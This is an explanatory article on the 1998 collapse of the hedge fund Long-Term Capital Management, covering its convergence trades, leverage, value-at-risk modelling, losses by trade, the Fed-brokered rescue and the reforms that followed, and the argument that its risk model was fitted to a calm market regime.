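# The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the danger of fitting strategies to one market regime

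## The fund's trades, borrowing and measures of risk

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a private investment partnership open to institutions and the rich and subject to few of the rules that bind banks and mutual funds. It began trading in February 1994 and for four years earned high returns that varied little from month to month. In August 1998 it lost 44 percent of its capital, and in September fourteen banks took it over. Writers on finance and risk often cite it as an example of a strategy that was tuned to one market environment and failed when that environment changed. Others blame imitators, the loss of funding, or the size of the positions. To judge between these explanations, a reader needs to know what the fund bought and sold, how it paid for its positions, and how it calculated what it could lose.

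### Founders and investors

John Meriwether founded LTCM after a career at Salomon Brothers, a New York investment bank known for bond trading. He joined Salomon in 1974 and in the 1980s built up its arbitrage group, whose traders bought one security, sold a close substitute and profited from the difference in price. By 1986 the group could use half the firm's capital, according to *John Meriwether by the numbers* (Muehring, 1996), a profile in *Institutional Investor*. Meriwether left Salomon after a 1991 scandal over another trader's rigged bids at US Treasury auctions.

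Much of the group followed John Meriwether to Greenwich, Connecticut, including Larry Hilibrand and Eric Rosenfeld, whom Meriwether had hired from the Harvard Business School. The other partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on option pricing, and David Mullins, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), who interviewed partners and rivals for *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, doubted the belief, encouraged by the academic names, that the fund was an experiment in advanced mathematics. Many of the price gaps that LTCM traded were visible without a sophisticated model. Meriwether told him that mathematics was "helpful" but that knowing how the bond market worked as an institution (who held which bonds, and why) was "more important", and he would not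 put on a trade until he thought he knew why the gap existed. The fund therefore usually had a reason, sound or not, to expect a pattern in old prices to continue, which weakens any claim that it had merely fitted the pattern.

The fund opened with $1.25 billion. *Case Study*, a University of Houston teaching text, reports that it had 80 initial investors, who each put in at least $10 million. Rich individuals supplied less than 4 percent of the capital, and financial institutions, mainly banks, supplied most of the rest. Investors agreed to leave their money in for at least three years and paid a management fee of 2 percent a year plus 25 percent of profits, which was high even for a hedge fund (Muehring gives 1 and 20 percent for George Soros's firm). The partners put in nearly $150 million of their own money. By August 1997 the fund held $126 billion of assets, of which $6.7 billion was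 its own capital.

### Two convergence trades

A convergence trade means buying one asset and selling a similar, more expensive one, to profit if their prices move closer together. The simplest example uses two US government bonds. The Treasury periodically sells a new 30-year bond, and traders call the latest issue "on the run" and the earlier ones "off the run". The latest issue is the easiest to buy and sell, because pension funds and insurers hold many of the older bonds and rarely trade them. Investors who may need to sell quickly will pay a little more for it. Paying more for the same interest means accepting a lower yield, which is the yearly return a bond offers at its current price. In the 1990s the gap in yield between the newest 30-year bond and the one before it was seldom much more than a tenth of a percentage point, or 10 basis points.

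A fund trades the gap by buying the older bond and selling the newest one short, which means borrowing it from an owner, selling it, and planning to buy it back later and return it. The Treasury eventually issues another 30-year bond. The one the fund sold then loses its special status, and the two yields should move closer together. If interest rates rise generally, the fund loses money on the bond it owns but gains about as much on the bond it owes, so it is betting only on the gap.

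The bet earns very little per dollar of bonds. The price of a 30-year bond with a 6 percent coupon moves by roughly 0.14 percent for each basis point of yield, so if a gap of 10 basis points closed, a fund with $100 million on each side would make about $1.4 million before costs. If many traders want to short the same bond, borrowing it becomes expensive, and MacKenzie notes that such a squeeze can wipe out the profit or force the trader to close at a loss. The gap may also double to 20 basis points before it closes, leaving the fund down about $1.4 million in the meantime.

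LTCM's swap trades worked on the same principle with more parts. In an interest-rate swap two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum that neither hands over. One pays a fixed rate for the life of the contract and the other pays a floating rate that resets every few months, in the 1990s usually Libor, the rate at which highly rated banks lent to one another. The swap spread is the fixed rate minus the yield of a government bond of similar maturity. MacKenzie's worked case is a trade that gained if this spread rose. A position of that kind has three parts:

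1. The fund buys a Treasury bond and receives its yield, y.
2. It borrows nearly all of the purchase price against the bond and pays a short-term rate, r.
3. It enters a swap in which it pays the fixed rate, s, and receives Libor, L.

Adding up what comes in and what goes out gives the running income, which traders call the carry:

carry = (y − r) + (L − s) = (L − r) − (s − y)

The last bracket is the swap spread. The fund therefore earns income while it waits if Libor exceeds its own borrowing rate by more than the swap spread, and loses money if the gap is smaller. One half of the sum can easily mislead on its own. In November 2015, according to figures that the consultancy Finadium took from the analyst Tod Skarecky, a five-year Treasury yielded 1.688 percent and the matching swap cost 1.578 percent, an apparent gain of 11 basis points a year. But borrowing against the bond cost 45 basis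 points and Libor brought in only 34, which cancelled the gain.

The larger profit comes from a move in the spread itself. If the market's fixed rate rises relative to the bond yield, the fund can close the whole position at a gain, because it locked in its own fixed rate before the rise. In MacKenzie's example, LTCM held a $5 billion position on $100–125 million of its own capital. About $50 million covered what lenders would not finance, and the other $50–75 million was "risk capital", held in case prices moved against the fund. The trade made $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7 percent of the position but 28 percent (35/125) to 35 percent (35/100) of the capital LTCM committed.

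If the bond had ten years to run, its price would have changed by about 7 percent for each percentage point of yield, making each basis point on the spread worth about $3.5 million. A rise of only ten basis points would then account for the entire profit, while a fall of the same size would have used up between half and 70 percent of the risk capital.

LTCM's partners saw a safeguard in the structure of such trades. A fund that holds the bond until it matures and the swap until it expires can ignore every fluctuation in between. MacKenzie reports that people took the essence of convergence arbitrage to be that a position held to the end must make money. The carry formula shows that this is slightly too strong for the swap trade. The fund locks in s − y on the first day, but L − r floats, and the trade makes money at maturity only if L − r averages more than s − y over the life of the bond.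 A bigger uncertainty is whether the fund can hold the position that long with borrowed money. Hedge funds still run the trade, now on a far larger scale. Hedgeweek, citing the Bank for International Settlements, put its bond side at about $631 billion, more than double the figure for early 2024.

### Repo, haircuts and leverage

Without borrowing, these trades would not be worth making, because a return of 0.7 percent on $5 billion is less than a savings account pays. The fund borrowed mostly through repurchase agreements, known as repo. A fund that wants a $100 bond hands the bond to a lender as security, receives perhaps $98, and promises to buy the bond back for slightly more than it received. The difference is the interest. The lender holds back the other $2, called the haircut, to protect itself if the fund defaults when the bond has fallen in value. MacKenzie puts the usual haircut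 on US government bonds at around 2 percent. Rosenfeld told him that arranging repo at Salomon had been "almost like a clerk's job", and credited Meriwether with making it an integral part of the trading business.

The haircut limits how much a fund can borrow. If the fund must put up 2 percent of each purchase, a dollar of capital supports at most $50 of bonds. In the swap example, the haircut came to about 1 percent, and most of LTCM's capital was a cushion it chose to add. Lenders can also raise the haircut. If it goes from 2 to 4 percent, a fund with nothing in reserve must double its capital or sell half its bonds. LTCM and its trading partners also marked their contracts to market, which meant revaluing them at current prices and having the side that had lost hand over collateral to cover the change. The fund therefore had to give up cash or bonds at once for a paper loss, even on a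 trade that was certain to pay in ten years.

The leverage ratio is total assets divided by the fund's own capital. If assets return a percent, borrowing costs b percent and the ratio is L (no longer Libor), then

return on capital = b + L × (a − b)

If borrowing costs 5 percent and assets earn 6, an investor with no debt makes 6 percent on capital, and a fund with a 25:1 ratio of assets to capital makes 30 percent. If the assets earn 4 percent, the investor makes 4 percent and the fund loses 20. LTCM's ratio moved between 14:1 and 31:1 from June 1994 to December 1997, and it was high at the end of that period partly because LTCM had just returned capital to its investors. A fall of about 7 percent in the net value of the assets wipes out the capital at 14:1, compared with a little over 3 percent at 31:1.

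Such ratios, on their own, are an incomplete measure of risk. A fund that owns $1 billion of one Treasury bond and owes $1 billion of a nearly identical one has a large balance sheet but a small exposure. A swap, by contrast, adds risk while adding almost nothing to total assets. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) therefore distinguishes balance-sheet leverage from economic leverage, which is risk relative to capital. The report came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. Of the two measures, only balance-sheet leverage is easy to observe.

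| Year | Return before fees | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (from February) | 28.1% | 19.9% |
| 1995 | 59.0% | 42.8% |
| 1996 | 61.5% | 40.8% |
| 1997 | mid to high twenties (inferred from fees) | slightly under 20% |

The return figures for 1994 to 1996 are MacKenzie's, and the 1997 net return comes from the Working Group. Muehring, working from internal documents, gives a 1994 return of 26.5 percent before fees. The fee terms support MacKenzie's figure of 28.1 percent, because deducting the management fee and then a quarter of the remainder leaves 19.8 percent, almost exactly what investors received. The same calculation matches the net return for 1995 but is about four percentage points too high for 1996, so the return before fees inferred for 1997 is rough.

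These returns required little profit per dollar of assets. At a leverage ratio of 25:1, a gross return of 59 percent on capital required a profit of about 2.4 cents a year after interest on each dollar of assets.

### Volatility, correlation and value at risk

Investors admired the steadiness of the returns as much as their size. The usual measure of steadiness is volatility, the standard deviation of returns. For n monthly returns r₁ … rₙ with average r̄, the yearly figure is

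σ = √12 × √[ Σ(rₜ − r̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Multiplying monthly volatility by √12 gives annual volatility, assuming that one month's return does not help to predict the next. LTCM had told investors to expect volatility of 20 percent a year; MacKenzie gives the actual figure as 11 percent. *TA Solution*, a set of university course notes, uses the fund's returns up to July 1998, after fees and in excess of the Treasury bill rate. It finds volatility of 11.2 percent, almost the same as the US stock market's over those months.

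Muehring reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.35 for the fund's first 31 months. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, and a manager who sustains a ratio of 1 is doing well. The figure came from an LTCM investor and assumes a net return of 48.3 percent a year, which is inconsistent with the rest of Muehring's article. Compounding the article's own net returns for 1994, 1995 and the first nine months of 1996 gives about 37 percent a year and a ratio nearer 3, which is still extraordinary. By July 1998, the ratio for the fund's whole life had fallen to 1.4, based on the numbers in *TA Solution*.

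The fund's low volatility depended on holding many largely unrelated trades. Besides swaps and Treasuries, LTCM traded mortgage-backed bonds, took positions on company mergers, and sold long-dated options on stock indices. It held shares in Shell and shorted Royal Dutch. The two companies split a single stream of income 60:40, but their shares traded out of line with that ratio. LTCM also bought Italian government bonds, which were cheap partly because foreigners had to reclaim a 12.5 percent tax on the interest. People close to the fund told Muehring that a trade built on Italian tax rules had brought in nearly a third of the fund's profits since it began, which would mean that LTCM's income was less diverse than its range of trades suggested.

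Correlation measures how far two returns move together:

ρ = covariance(x, y) / (σₓ × σᵧ)

It runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in step). Its effect on a portfolio is large. With n positions that each have standard deviation s, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the whole is

σ(portfolio) = s × √[ n + n(n − 1)ρ ]

LTCM had thirteen major positions in August 1998. If each had a standard deviation of $10 million and they were uncorrelated, the total would have a standard deviation of $36 million. The total would rise to $53 million at a correlation of 0.1, $95 million at 0.5, and $130 million at 1, where diversification no longer reduces risk. LTCM observed correlations of 0.1 or less in five years of data, and it used higher ones in its risk model as a margin of safety. With this many positions, an error in the correlations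 distorts the estimate of total risk more than an error about any single trade.

Value at risk (VaR) condenses all this into one sum of money. It is the loss that a model says the fund will exceed only with a small stated probability p over a stated period:

probability(loss > VaR) = p

If changes follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, a position that gains or loses V dollars per basis point has

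VaR = V × (z × σ × √T − m)

where σ is the yearly standard deviation in basis points, T the period in years, m the gain that the model expects, and z a number from the normal table (2.33 for p = 1 percent, 1.64 for 5 percent).

Rosenfeld told MacKenzie that LTCM put the "equilibrium value" of the dollar swap spread at around 30 basis points and its standard deviation at about 15 basis points a year. The $5 billion trade is again assumed to gain or lose $3.5 million per basis point. If the spread starts at 30, the model expects no gain (m = 0) and the carry is small enough to leave out. Over one year at 1 percent, the adverse move is then 2.33 × 15 = 35 basis points and the VaR is about $122 million, which happens to be close to all the capital LTCM had put behind the trade. Over one month, the adverse move is 35/√12, or 10 basis points, and the VaR is $35 million.

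The assumed equilibrium value affects this calculation as much as the standard deviation does. If a fund bets on a fall in the spread when it stands at 45, and its model predicts a return to 30 within the year, m is 15 and the one-year adverse move drops from 35 basis points to 20. The further the spread is from its assumed normal level, the safer a bet on its return appears. This reasoning is sound if the normal level has not changed, but otherwise it would justify the largest positions at the worst time.

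VaR also leaves out the size of the losses beyond the threshold. In the monthly record up to July 1998, *TA Solution* finds that LTCM lost more than 2.6 percent after fees in only one month out of twenty, but the average loss in those months was 6.9 percent. Stress tests address this gap by calculating the loss in a chosen disaster, whatever its estimated probability. LTCM ran them alongside its VaR model, and the London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets* mentions two of its scenarios: a collapse of European monetary union, and stock exchanges falling by a third in a day.

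### Regimes and bad draws

Every number in these formulas is estimated from a sample of past prices and adjusted by judgement, so using it assumes that future prices will behave like those in the sample. A market regime is a period in which volatilities, correlations and the ease of trading stay roughly stable. A regime shift is a change in those properties large enough to make estimates from the earlier period misleading. A rare bad draw, by contrast, is an unlikely result from a process that has not changed, such as ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

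The same event can be either one. With a standard deviation of 15 basis points a year, the dollar swap spread has a monthly standard deviation of 4.3. Suppose that it rises by 15 in one month. Under the old regime this is a move of about three and a half standard deviations, which the normal curve allows about once in 3,700 months. If volatility has tripled, the same rise should come about one month in eight. A trader who had thought such a shift only 1 percent likely in any given month should, by Bayes' rule, now think it about 80 percent likely:

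(0.01 × 0.124) / (0.01 × 0.124 + 0.99 × 0.00027) ≈ 0.82

If a loss is a bad draw, the old estimates still hold, next month will probably be ordinary, and the wider spread is a better bargain than before. But if the market has shifted, adding to the position is a mistake, because the old equilibrium and correlations are no longer reliable guides.

A third possibility is that the old regime always produced large moves more often than the normal curve allows. In that case nothing has shifted and the model was wrong from the start, though a short sample might not have revealed the error. One month's prices are not enough to distinguish a bad draw, a regime shift and a model that was always wrong. If large moves continue for months, a bad draw becomes a less likely explanation. An identifiable cause is stronger evidence of a shift, because with hindsight anyone can divide a price series into "regimes"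 and call each boundary a shift.

LTCM's figures implied about a 2 percent chance that a dollar swap spread starting at 30 basis points would be below zero a year later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the spread fell below zero and stayed there for longer than a month or two. Du, Hébert and Li (2022), in *Intermediary Balance Sheets and the Treasury Yield Curve*, call this a "regime change" in the Treasury market and tie it to the large dealers in government bonds. In the published version, Du, Hébert and Li (2023) describe how dealers went from owing more Treasuries than they owned before the crisis to owning more than they owed after it, while the spread went from positive to negative. In principle, a trader could profit from a negative spread with the trade in MacKenzie's example, buying the bond and paying fixed on the swap. Boyarchenko, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Swap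 Spreads*, point out that this trade, if held to maturity, would be a true arbitrage if interest rates were the only risk. A trader who made it expecting the spread to return to 30 basis points would have been relying on an average from a market in which dealers still owed more Treasuries than they owned.

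## The losses of 1998 and the rescue

LTCM started 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and had roughly $400 million left when the banks took control in late September. Almost nobody disputes the order of events or the size of the losses, but people disagree about what caused them and whether the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, was right to help arrange a rescue.

### From May to September

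The fund lost between 6 and 7 percent in May. June was its worst month up to then, with a loss of 10.1 percent, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998). The partners cut their emerging-market positions and sold bond futures and other easily traded instruments. At the same time, Meriwether told an executive of the Swiss bank UBS that the fund was adding to its core bond trades. In early July, Salomon closed its American bond arbitrage desk, which had held similar positions. At the end of July, LTCM still had $4.1 billion, about 15 percent less than in January.

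On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on 281 billion roubles ($13.5 billion) of government debt. Many foreign holders of that debt had bought protection against a fall in the rouble from Russian banks. Edwards (1999), in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, reports that those banks refused to pay, invoking clauses that excuse a party from performing in extraordinary circumstances. Investors who had thought they were hedged now had losses to cover. LTCM had little at stake in Russia itself, but according to Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, banks and funds with Russian losses sold assets in other markets, including some that LTCM also owned.

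A flight to quality followed, in which investors suddenly shifted from riskier or less liquid assets to safe, easily traded ones. According to Edwards, the extra yield that investors demanded on emerging-market bonds over US Treasuries rose from 3.3 percentage points in October 1997 to 6 points in July 1998 and 17 points by 10 September. At the start of 1998, after the Asian financial crisis, LTCM had judged many such gaps too wide and had bet that they would narrow.

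Friday 21 August was the worst day. By 11 a.m. the fund had lost $150 million on the shares of two telecommunications companies involved in a takeover. It then lost $100 million on a trade in the US bond market and another $100 million on a similar trade in Britain. Siconolfi and colleagues put the day's total loss at half a billion dollars, while Times Higher Education put it at $550 million. Either figure was about a seventh of the fund's capital. Nearly half the partners were away, and Meriwether was at a dinner in Beijing. When the partners spoke on Sunday, those in Tokyo and London reported that their markets had no buyers and no sellers.

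In August LTCM lost $1.8 billion, or 44 percent of its capital, which left it with $2.3 billion. The partners tried to raise new money before the loss became public. They asked the investment bank Merrill Lynch for $300–500 million and George Soros's firm for $500 million, and Larry Hilibrand flew to Omaha to see the investor Warren Buffett. All of them declined. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors that the fund had lost 52 percent since January, and he offered reduced fees to anyone who would put in more. The letter leaked within days. More losses followed, and by 18 September the partners feared that another bad day, combined with lenders' growing demands for collateral, would leave the fund unable to pay.

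### Losses by type of trade

The best-known breakdown of the losses comes from the journalist Roger Lowenstein's book *When Genius Failed* (2000).

| Trade | Loss in 1998 ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Swap spreads | 1,600 | 36% |
| Options on stock indices | 1,300 | 29% |
| Russia and other emerging markets | 430 | 10% |
| Bets on the direction of developed markets | 371 | 8% |
| Pairs of related shares, such as Royal Dutch and Shell | 286 | 6% |
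| Gaps between bonds of different maturities | 215 | 5% |
| Shares in the S&P 500 index | 203 | 5% |
| High-yield corporate bonds | 100 | 2% |
| Company mergers | about 0 | 0% |

Long-Term Capital Management lost about $4.5 billion in 1998, nearly two-thirds of it on swap spreads and index options. Russia and all other emerging markets together accounted for less than a tenth. Merger trades caused the largest losses on the morning of 21 August but roughly broke even over the year.

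The flight to quality directly caused the swap losses. In 1998 LTCM's swap trades mostly ran the opposite way to MacKenzie's example, so the fund gained if swap spreads fell and lost if they rose. Investors who rushed into government bonds pushed down the bonds' yields. The fixed rates on swaps did not fall as far, so the spread between the two widened.

LTCM also lost money on long-dated options it had sold, which obliged it to pay the buyer if a stock index ended beyond a set level. These options are worth more when the index could swing further, so their price rises with implied volatility, the volatility at which an option model reproduces the market price. Ignoring interest and dividends, the standard model values a five-year option struck at today's index level at about 18 percent of the index if volatility is 20 percent a year, and about 26 percent if volatility is 30 percent. A fund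 that had sold the option at the lower price would owe nearly 50 percent more, even if the index had not moved. Under mark-to-market terms, it would have to cover the difference at once.

Russia's default set off the losses, but most of them arose in markets with no direct link to Russia. An explanation of the collapse has to account above all for changes in swap spreads and the price of stock-market volatility.

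### The rescue

McDonough (1998), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the negotiations to Congress a week after they ended. The New York Fed is the part of the central bank that deals directly with financial markets. On Sunday 20 September its head of markets, Peter Fisher, visited LTCM with a Treasury official and found that the positions were much larger than other traders imagined. On Tuesday morning Fisher met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and UBS soon joined them. Two teams from these firms studied taking over LTCM's bond and share positions and concluded that neither was feasible. Another team drafted a plan for LTCM's main creditors to buy the fund jointly. That evening the four firms presented the plan to a larger group at the New York Fed, with the aim of having sixteen firms pay $250 million each.

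A rival offer came on Wednesday morning, just before the group was due to meet again. Buffett would put in at least $3 billion, the insurer AIG $700 million and Goldman Sachs $300 million. According to Edwards, the bid would have cut the partners' stake to 5 percent and removed Meriwether. McDonough suspended the creditors' talks while LTCM considered it. The bidders wanted an answer by 12:30, and Meriwether turned them down, saying he could not get his investors' approval in time. The obstacle may have been real, since LTCM's trading partners would also have had to agree to the transfer of their contracts. But Edwards notes that Meriwether may have been playing "chicken" with the New York Fed. He knew there was an alternative, because some of the banks had called LTCM the night before to discuss the terms of the joint purchase.

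The creditors met again at one o'clock and settled by about six. Fourteen firms agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90 percent of the fund, which left the old investors with a tenth, worth about $400 million. Eleven firms paid $300 million each and three paid less, including Lehman Brothers, which offered $100 million. Two firms declined, including Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades and whose chief executive said that it already carried enough risk from doing so. The Fed provided no money and no guarantee. The new owners kept the partners on to help run down the positions. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, explained that the creditors had left the old owners a tenth partly to give the managers a reason to stay.

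Markets stayed unsettled for a time after the purchase, and the fund kept losing money. On 14 October BankAmerica wrote off $372 million of a loan to another hedge fund, D. E. Shaw, and took over Shaw's $20 billion bond portfolio. The next day the Fed cut its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 5 percent. It had already cut once in September, but this time it acted between scheduled meetings, which it rarely does. Markets then recovered, and LTCM had made $100 million from the recovery by mid-November. The consortium finished liquidating LTCM's portfolio by December 1999, and its members got their money back with a small profit.

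### Who lost money

The sixteen partners lost the most relative to what they had. Their stakes fell from $1.6 billion early in the year to $30 million, and four of them also owed nearly $43 million on personal loans. Hilibrand asked the consortium to use part of the new money to help the partners repay their loans, but it refused.

UBS lost $680 million on LTCM. Under an arrangement devised by Myron Scholes, the bank had bought more than $1 billion of LTCM shares, and the partners had paid it $320 million for the right to buy $800 million of them at a fixed price within seven years. The partners would have profited from any rise and paid less tax than on ordinary income, while UBS bore the loss if the shares fell. A 90% loss on the shares, less the $320 million, roughly accounts for the bank's loss. UBS's chairman and three other executives resigned.

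Early outside investors did much better, because LTCM had returned $2.7 billion at the end of 1997. Edwards cites a calculation for someone who invested in February 1994 and withdrew all accumulated profit when the fund returned that money. By mid-September 1998, this investor was still ahead by about 90 cents on each dollar, or 15 percent a year. Investors who came late or could not withdraw lost nearly everything. LTCM's lenders and trading partners avoided the losses that a default would have caused.

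### The case for intervention

McDonough and Greenspan, then chairman of the Fed, argued that a sudden default could have stopped important markets from working. McDonough conceded that LTCM's trading partners might have lost several billion dollars, but he said that this alone would not have justified getting involved. His concern was with what would follow:

1. LTCM misses a payment, and clauses in its contracts allow more than 75 lenders and trading partners to cancel at once.
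2. They all try to sell the collateral they hold and to replace the cancelled contracts, in markets where buyers are already scarce.
3. Prices move sharply, and investors who never dealt with LTCM lose money and sell too.
4. Nobody knows how far prices will go, so some credit and interest-rate markets stop functioning for a day or longer, and businesses find it harder and dearer to borrow.

Ordinary bankruptcy would not have prevented this. When an American company goes bankrupt, the law normally stops creditors from seizing its assets while a court sorts out their claims. Edwards points out that derivatives contracts were exempt, so LTCM's trading partners could have cancelled their contracts and sold the collateral immediately. Each would have had to move fast to protect itself, even though they would all have done better if they had all waited. On this view, the Fed filled roughly the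 role of a bankruptcy trustee, which the law did not provide for these contracts.

Both officials said the case for the rescue depended on market conditions at the time. Greenspan said that eighteen months earlier the fund's troubles "might scarcely have caused a ripple". McDonough said he might have judged differently if credit markets had not just been through the turmoil of August.

The first two steps are easy to accept because they follow from the contracts and the size of the positions. The last two are harder to assess because LTCM never defaulted. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reports LTCM's estimate that its top seventeen trading partners would have lost a total of $3–5 billion, with some firms losing $300–500 million each. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, adds that regulators did not expect such losses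 to bankrupt any major creditor. The eight American firms in the consortium each had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion of capital, so even a $500 million loss would have cost the smallest about a tenth of its capital. The case for the rescue therefore depends on the risk of markets seizing up rather than the risk of one bank bringing down another.

Economists disagreed on how likely that was. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) sorts their views into three groups. Some thought financial crises only reflect problems in the wider economy, and that markets settle by themselves once prices adjust. Others blamed specific defects such as poor disclosure, and a third group thought markets are inherently prone to panic. The Fed's reasoning makes most sense on the third view. The report also notes that the large securities firm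 Drexel Burnham Lambert had failed without wider damage. But Drexel mostly held securities it could sell. By 1998 about two dozen dealers handled more than 90 percent of a $70 trillion derivatives market, and many of their contracts had no ready buyer.

### The case against

Critics objected that the Fed had created moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect someone to shield them from the consequences. James Leach, chairman of the House banking committee, raised a version of this objection at the hearing published as *The President's Working Group Study on Hedge Funds* (1999). He said that officials had previously applied "too big to fail" only to banks with insured deposits. If a speculative fund with rich investors qualified, other large funds and their lenders might expect the same protection.

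Greenspan accepted that any official help that softens losses can encourage people to take more risk, but he thought the danger was small here. The owners had lost most of their money, and he argued that fear after a fire sale is a poor guide to how much risk people should take. His argument is stronger for the owners than for the creditors, who had let LTCM borrow so much and were spared a default by the rescue. The creditors did have to risk $3.6 billion of their own money, which is more than most rescued creditors do, but they got it back.

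A related complaint is that the rescue was less voluntary than officials claimed. McDonough told Congress that nobody at the Fed had pressured anyone, but Edwards found it hard to believe that the Fed's presence was not "implicitly coercive". Most firms seem to have had reason to join anyway, since a $300 million investment compared well with a possible loss of $300–500 million. Each would have done better still by letting the others pay. A meeting called by the central bank made it harder to refuse, although Bear Stearns did.

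Edwards compares repeated rescues to putting out every forest fire quickly, which lets dead wood build up and makes the fire that eventually escapes much worse. He adds that regulators are biased towards intervening because they are blamed for a crisis that happens while they are in charge, but not for the risks that build up later. He points out that the Fed could instead have let LTCM fail and then lent freely, against good collateral and at a penalty rate, to firms that ran short of cash. A 1991 law had widened the Fed's power to lend to firms other than banks.

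Edwards largely sides with the Fed. He thinks lending after a default would probably have worked but was almost certainly not the most efficient way to help. He also doubts that a single intervention would encourage more risk-taking than other measures, such as relaxing banks' capital rules in a crisis. He is more critical of bank regulation. If one hedge fund could endanger the financial system, he argues, regulators had failed to stop banks from taking imprudent risks with the fund. He wanted banks to disclose more about their trading and to raise part of their capital as uninsured short-term debt, whose holders would have a strong reason to monitor the banks.

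It is hard to tell whether the rescue encouraged later risk-taking. Lenders became more cautious at first. In surveys by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, cited by the GAO, every firm questioned had less exposure to hedge funds in mid-1999 than before the crisis, and many had tightened their terms, though exposure was already rising again. In 2008 the Fed went much further than it had in 1998 and put public money at risk to help J.P. Morgan's successor buy Bear Stearns. Interest rates, mortgage lending and bank regulation had all changed between the two rescues, so although critics can link them, nobody has isolated the effect of the first.

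Alquist and Lewis (2025), in *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*, review LTCM alongside other cases of hedge-fund distress. They call it an isolated case, the only one they examined in which a failing hedge fund posed a wide risk to the financial system, and they credit later reforms with making a repeat less likely. The Managed Funds Association, which represents the hedge-fund industry, published the review. Alquist works for the association, and Lewis was its consultant at the time. The association had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of 1998, so its acknowledgment of that danger is more credible. The claim that nothing similar has happened since is more favorable to the industry and deserves more scrutiny, particularly because central banks intervened to support markets in 2008 and 2020.

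### Recommendations and reforms

The GAO concluded that LTCM grew so large mainly because its creditors had ignored their own rules. Banks and securities firms had policies that required them to investigate a borrower's finances and strategy, but they relaxed those policies for LTCM because they trusted its famous partners, wanted its business and had enjoyed several good years.

Regulators missed the problem because each looked only at its own industry. LTCM sent its 1997 accounts, which showed leverage of about 28:1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives, to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. CFTC staff, who handled over a thousand such filings a year, checked the accounts for breaches of the futures rules, found none, and did not pass them on. When the Fed surveyed large banks about hedge funds that winter, the banks said the loans were well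 secured. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees securities firms, could not see much of those firms' business with LTCM because it took place in affiliated companies outside the SEC's authority. At four major firms, such affiliates held 41 percent of assets in 1998, up from 22 percent in 1994.

The President's Working Group, which saw excessive leverage as the main issue, did not propose to regulate hedge funds directly. It recommended that:

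- large hedge funds publish more frequent reports, including measures of risk
- public companies disclose their exposure to highly leveraged institutions
- the SEC and the CFTC gain the power to collect and check information from the affiliates
- Congress strengthen the right of trading partners to cancel contracts with a bankrupt firm and settle only the net amount owed

Greenspan declined to endorse the proposal on affiliates, while the GAO thought it did not go far enough. The GAO wanted Congress to consider letting the two agencies also set capital requirements for the affiliates and punish violations. It also asked regulators to share information across industries.

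Changes that needed no new law came quickly. In 1999 bank and securities regulators issued new guidance on lending to such funds, and twelve large banks drew up standards for assessing borrowers and testing for losses in markets where nobody is trading. Congress did not strengthen the cancellation and netting rights until 2005. Netting reduces what each firm can lose in a default, but the same rights let every firm cancel at the same time, which is what the Fed had feared in 1998.

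In testimony for the CFTC (1998), its chair, Brooksley Born, called LTCM a "wakeup call" about privately negotiated derivatives such as swaps, but in 2000 Congress passed a law that put most of them beyond her agency's reach. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme to supervise the largest securities groups, including their affiliates, but it closed the programme in September 2008 after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved many swaps into central clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. It also made most large hedge-fund managers register with the SEC, and they now report their borrowing and positions to regulators confidentially. Congress never passed a law requiring the public reports that the Working Group had wanted.

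## The view that the fund was fitted to a calm period

The reforms dealt mostly with lenders and disclosure, and left open why LTCM's own estimates of risk had been so far out. Jorion (2000), a finance professor at the University of California, Irvine, gave a statistical answer in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*. He argued that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short stretch of recent history and concentrated its positions on similar risks. He also criticised it for using the same estimates to choose positions and to measure their risk. In his view, this led the fund into trades that looked like arbitrage in recent data but were bets against extreme events, much like selling options.

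### What the risk model predicted

LTCM gave its investors the main outputs of its VaR model, which Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, takes from Jorion's paper. The standard deviation was $45 million a day and $206 million a month, on capital of about $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one times the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. Multiplying each by 2.33 gives the losses that the fund expected to exceed only 1 percent of the time, $105 million in a day and $480 million in a month. The standard deviations imply an annual volatility of about 14 percent of capital, close to the 14.5 percent that Meriwether gave MacKenzie for *Arbitrage*.

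| Period in 1998 | Loss ($ million) | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| May | 310 | 1.5 |
| June | 450 | 2.2 |
| 21 August (one day) | 550 | 12.2 |
| August | just over 1,700 | 8.3 |
| 21 September (one day) | 550 | 12.2 |

The losses in May and June were within the range the model allowed for, but the August loss was outside it. Rahl writes that a loss of 8.3 standard deviations should occur once in about 80 trillion years. Under a normal distribution, that is roughly right for a daily loss, but the wait for a monthly loss would be about twenty times longer, and either figure shows only that the model was wrong.

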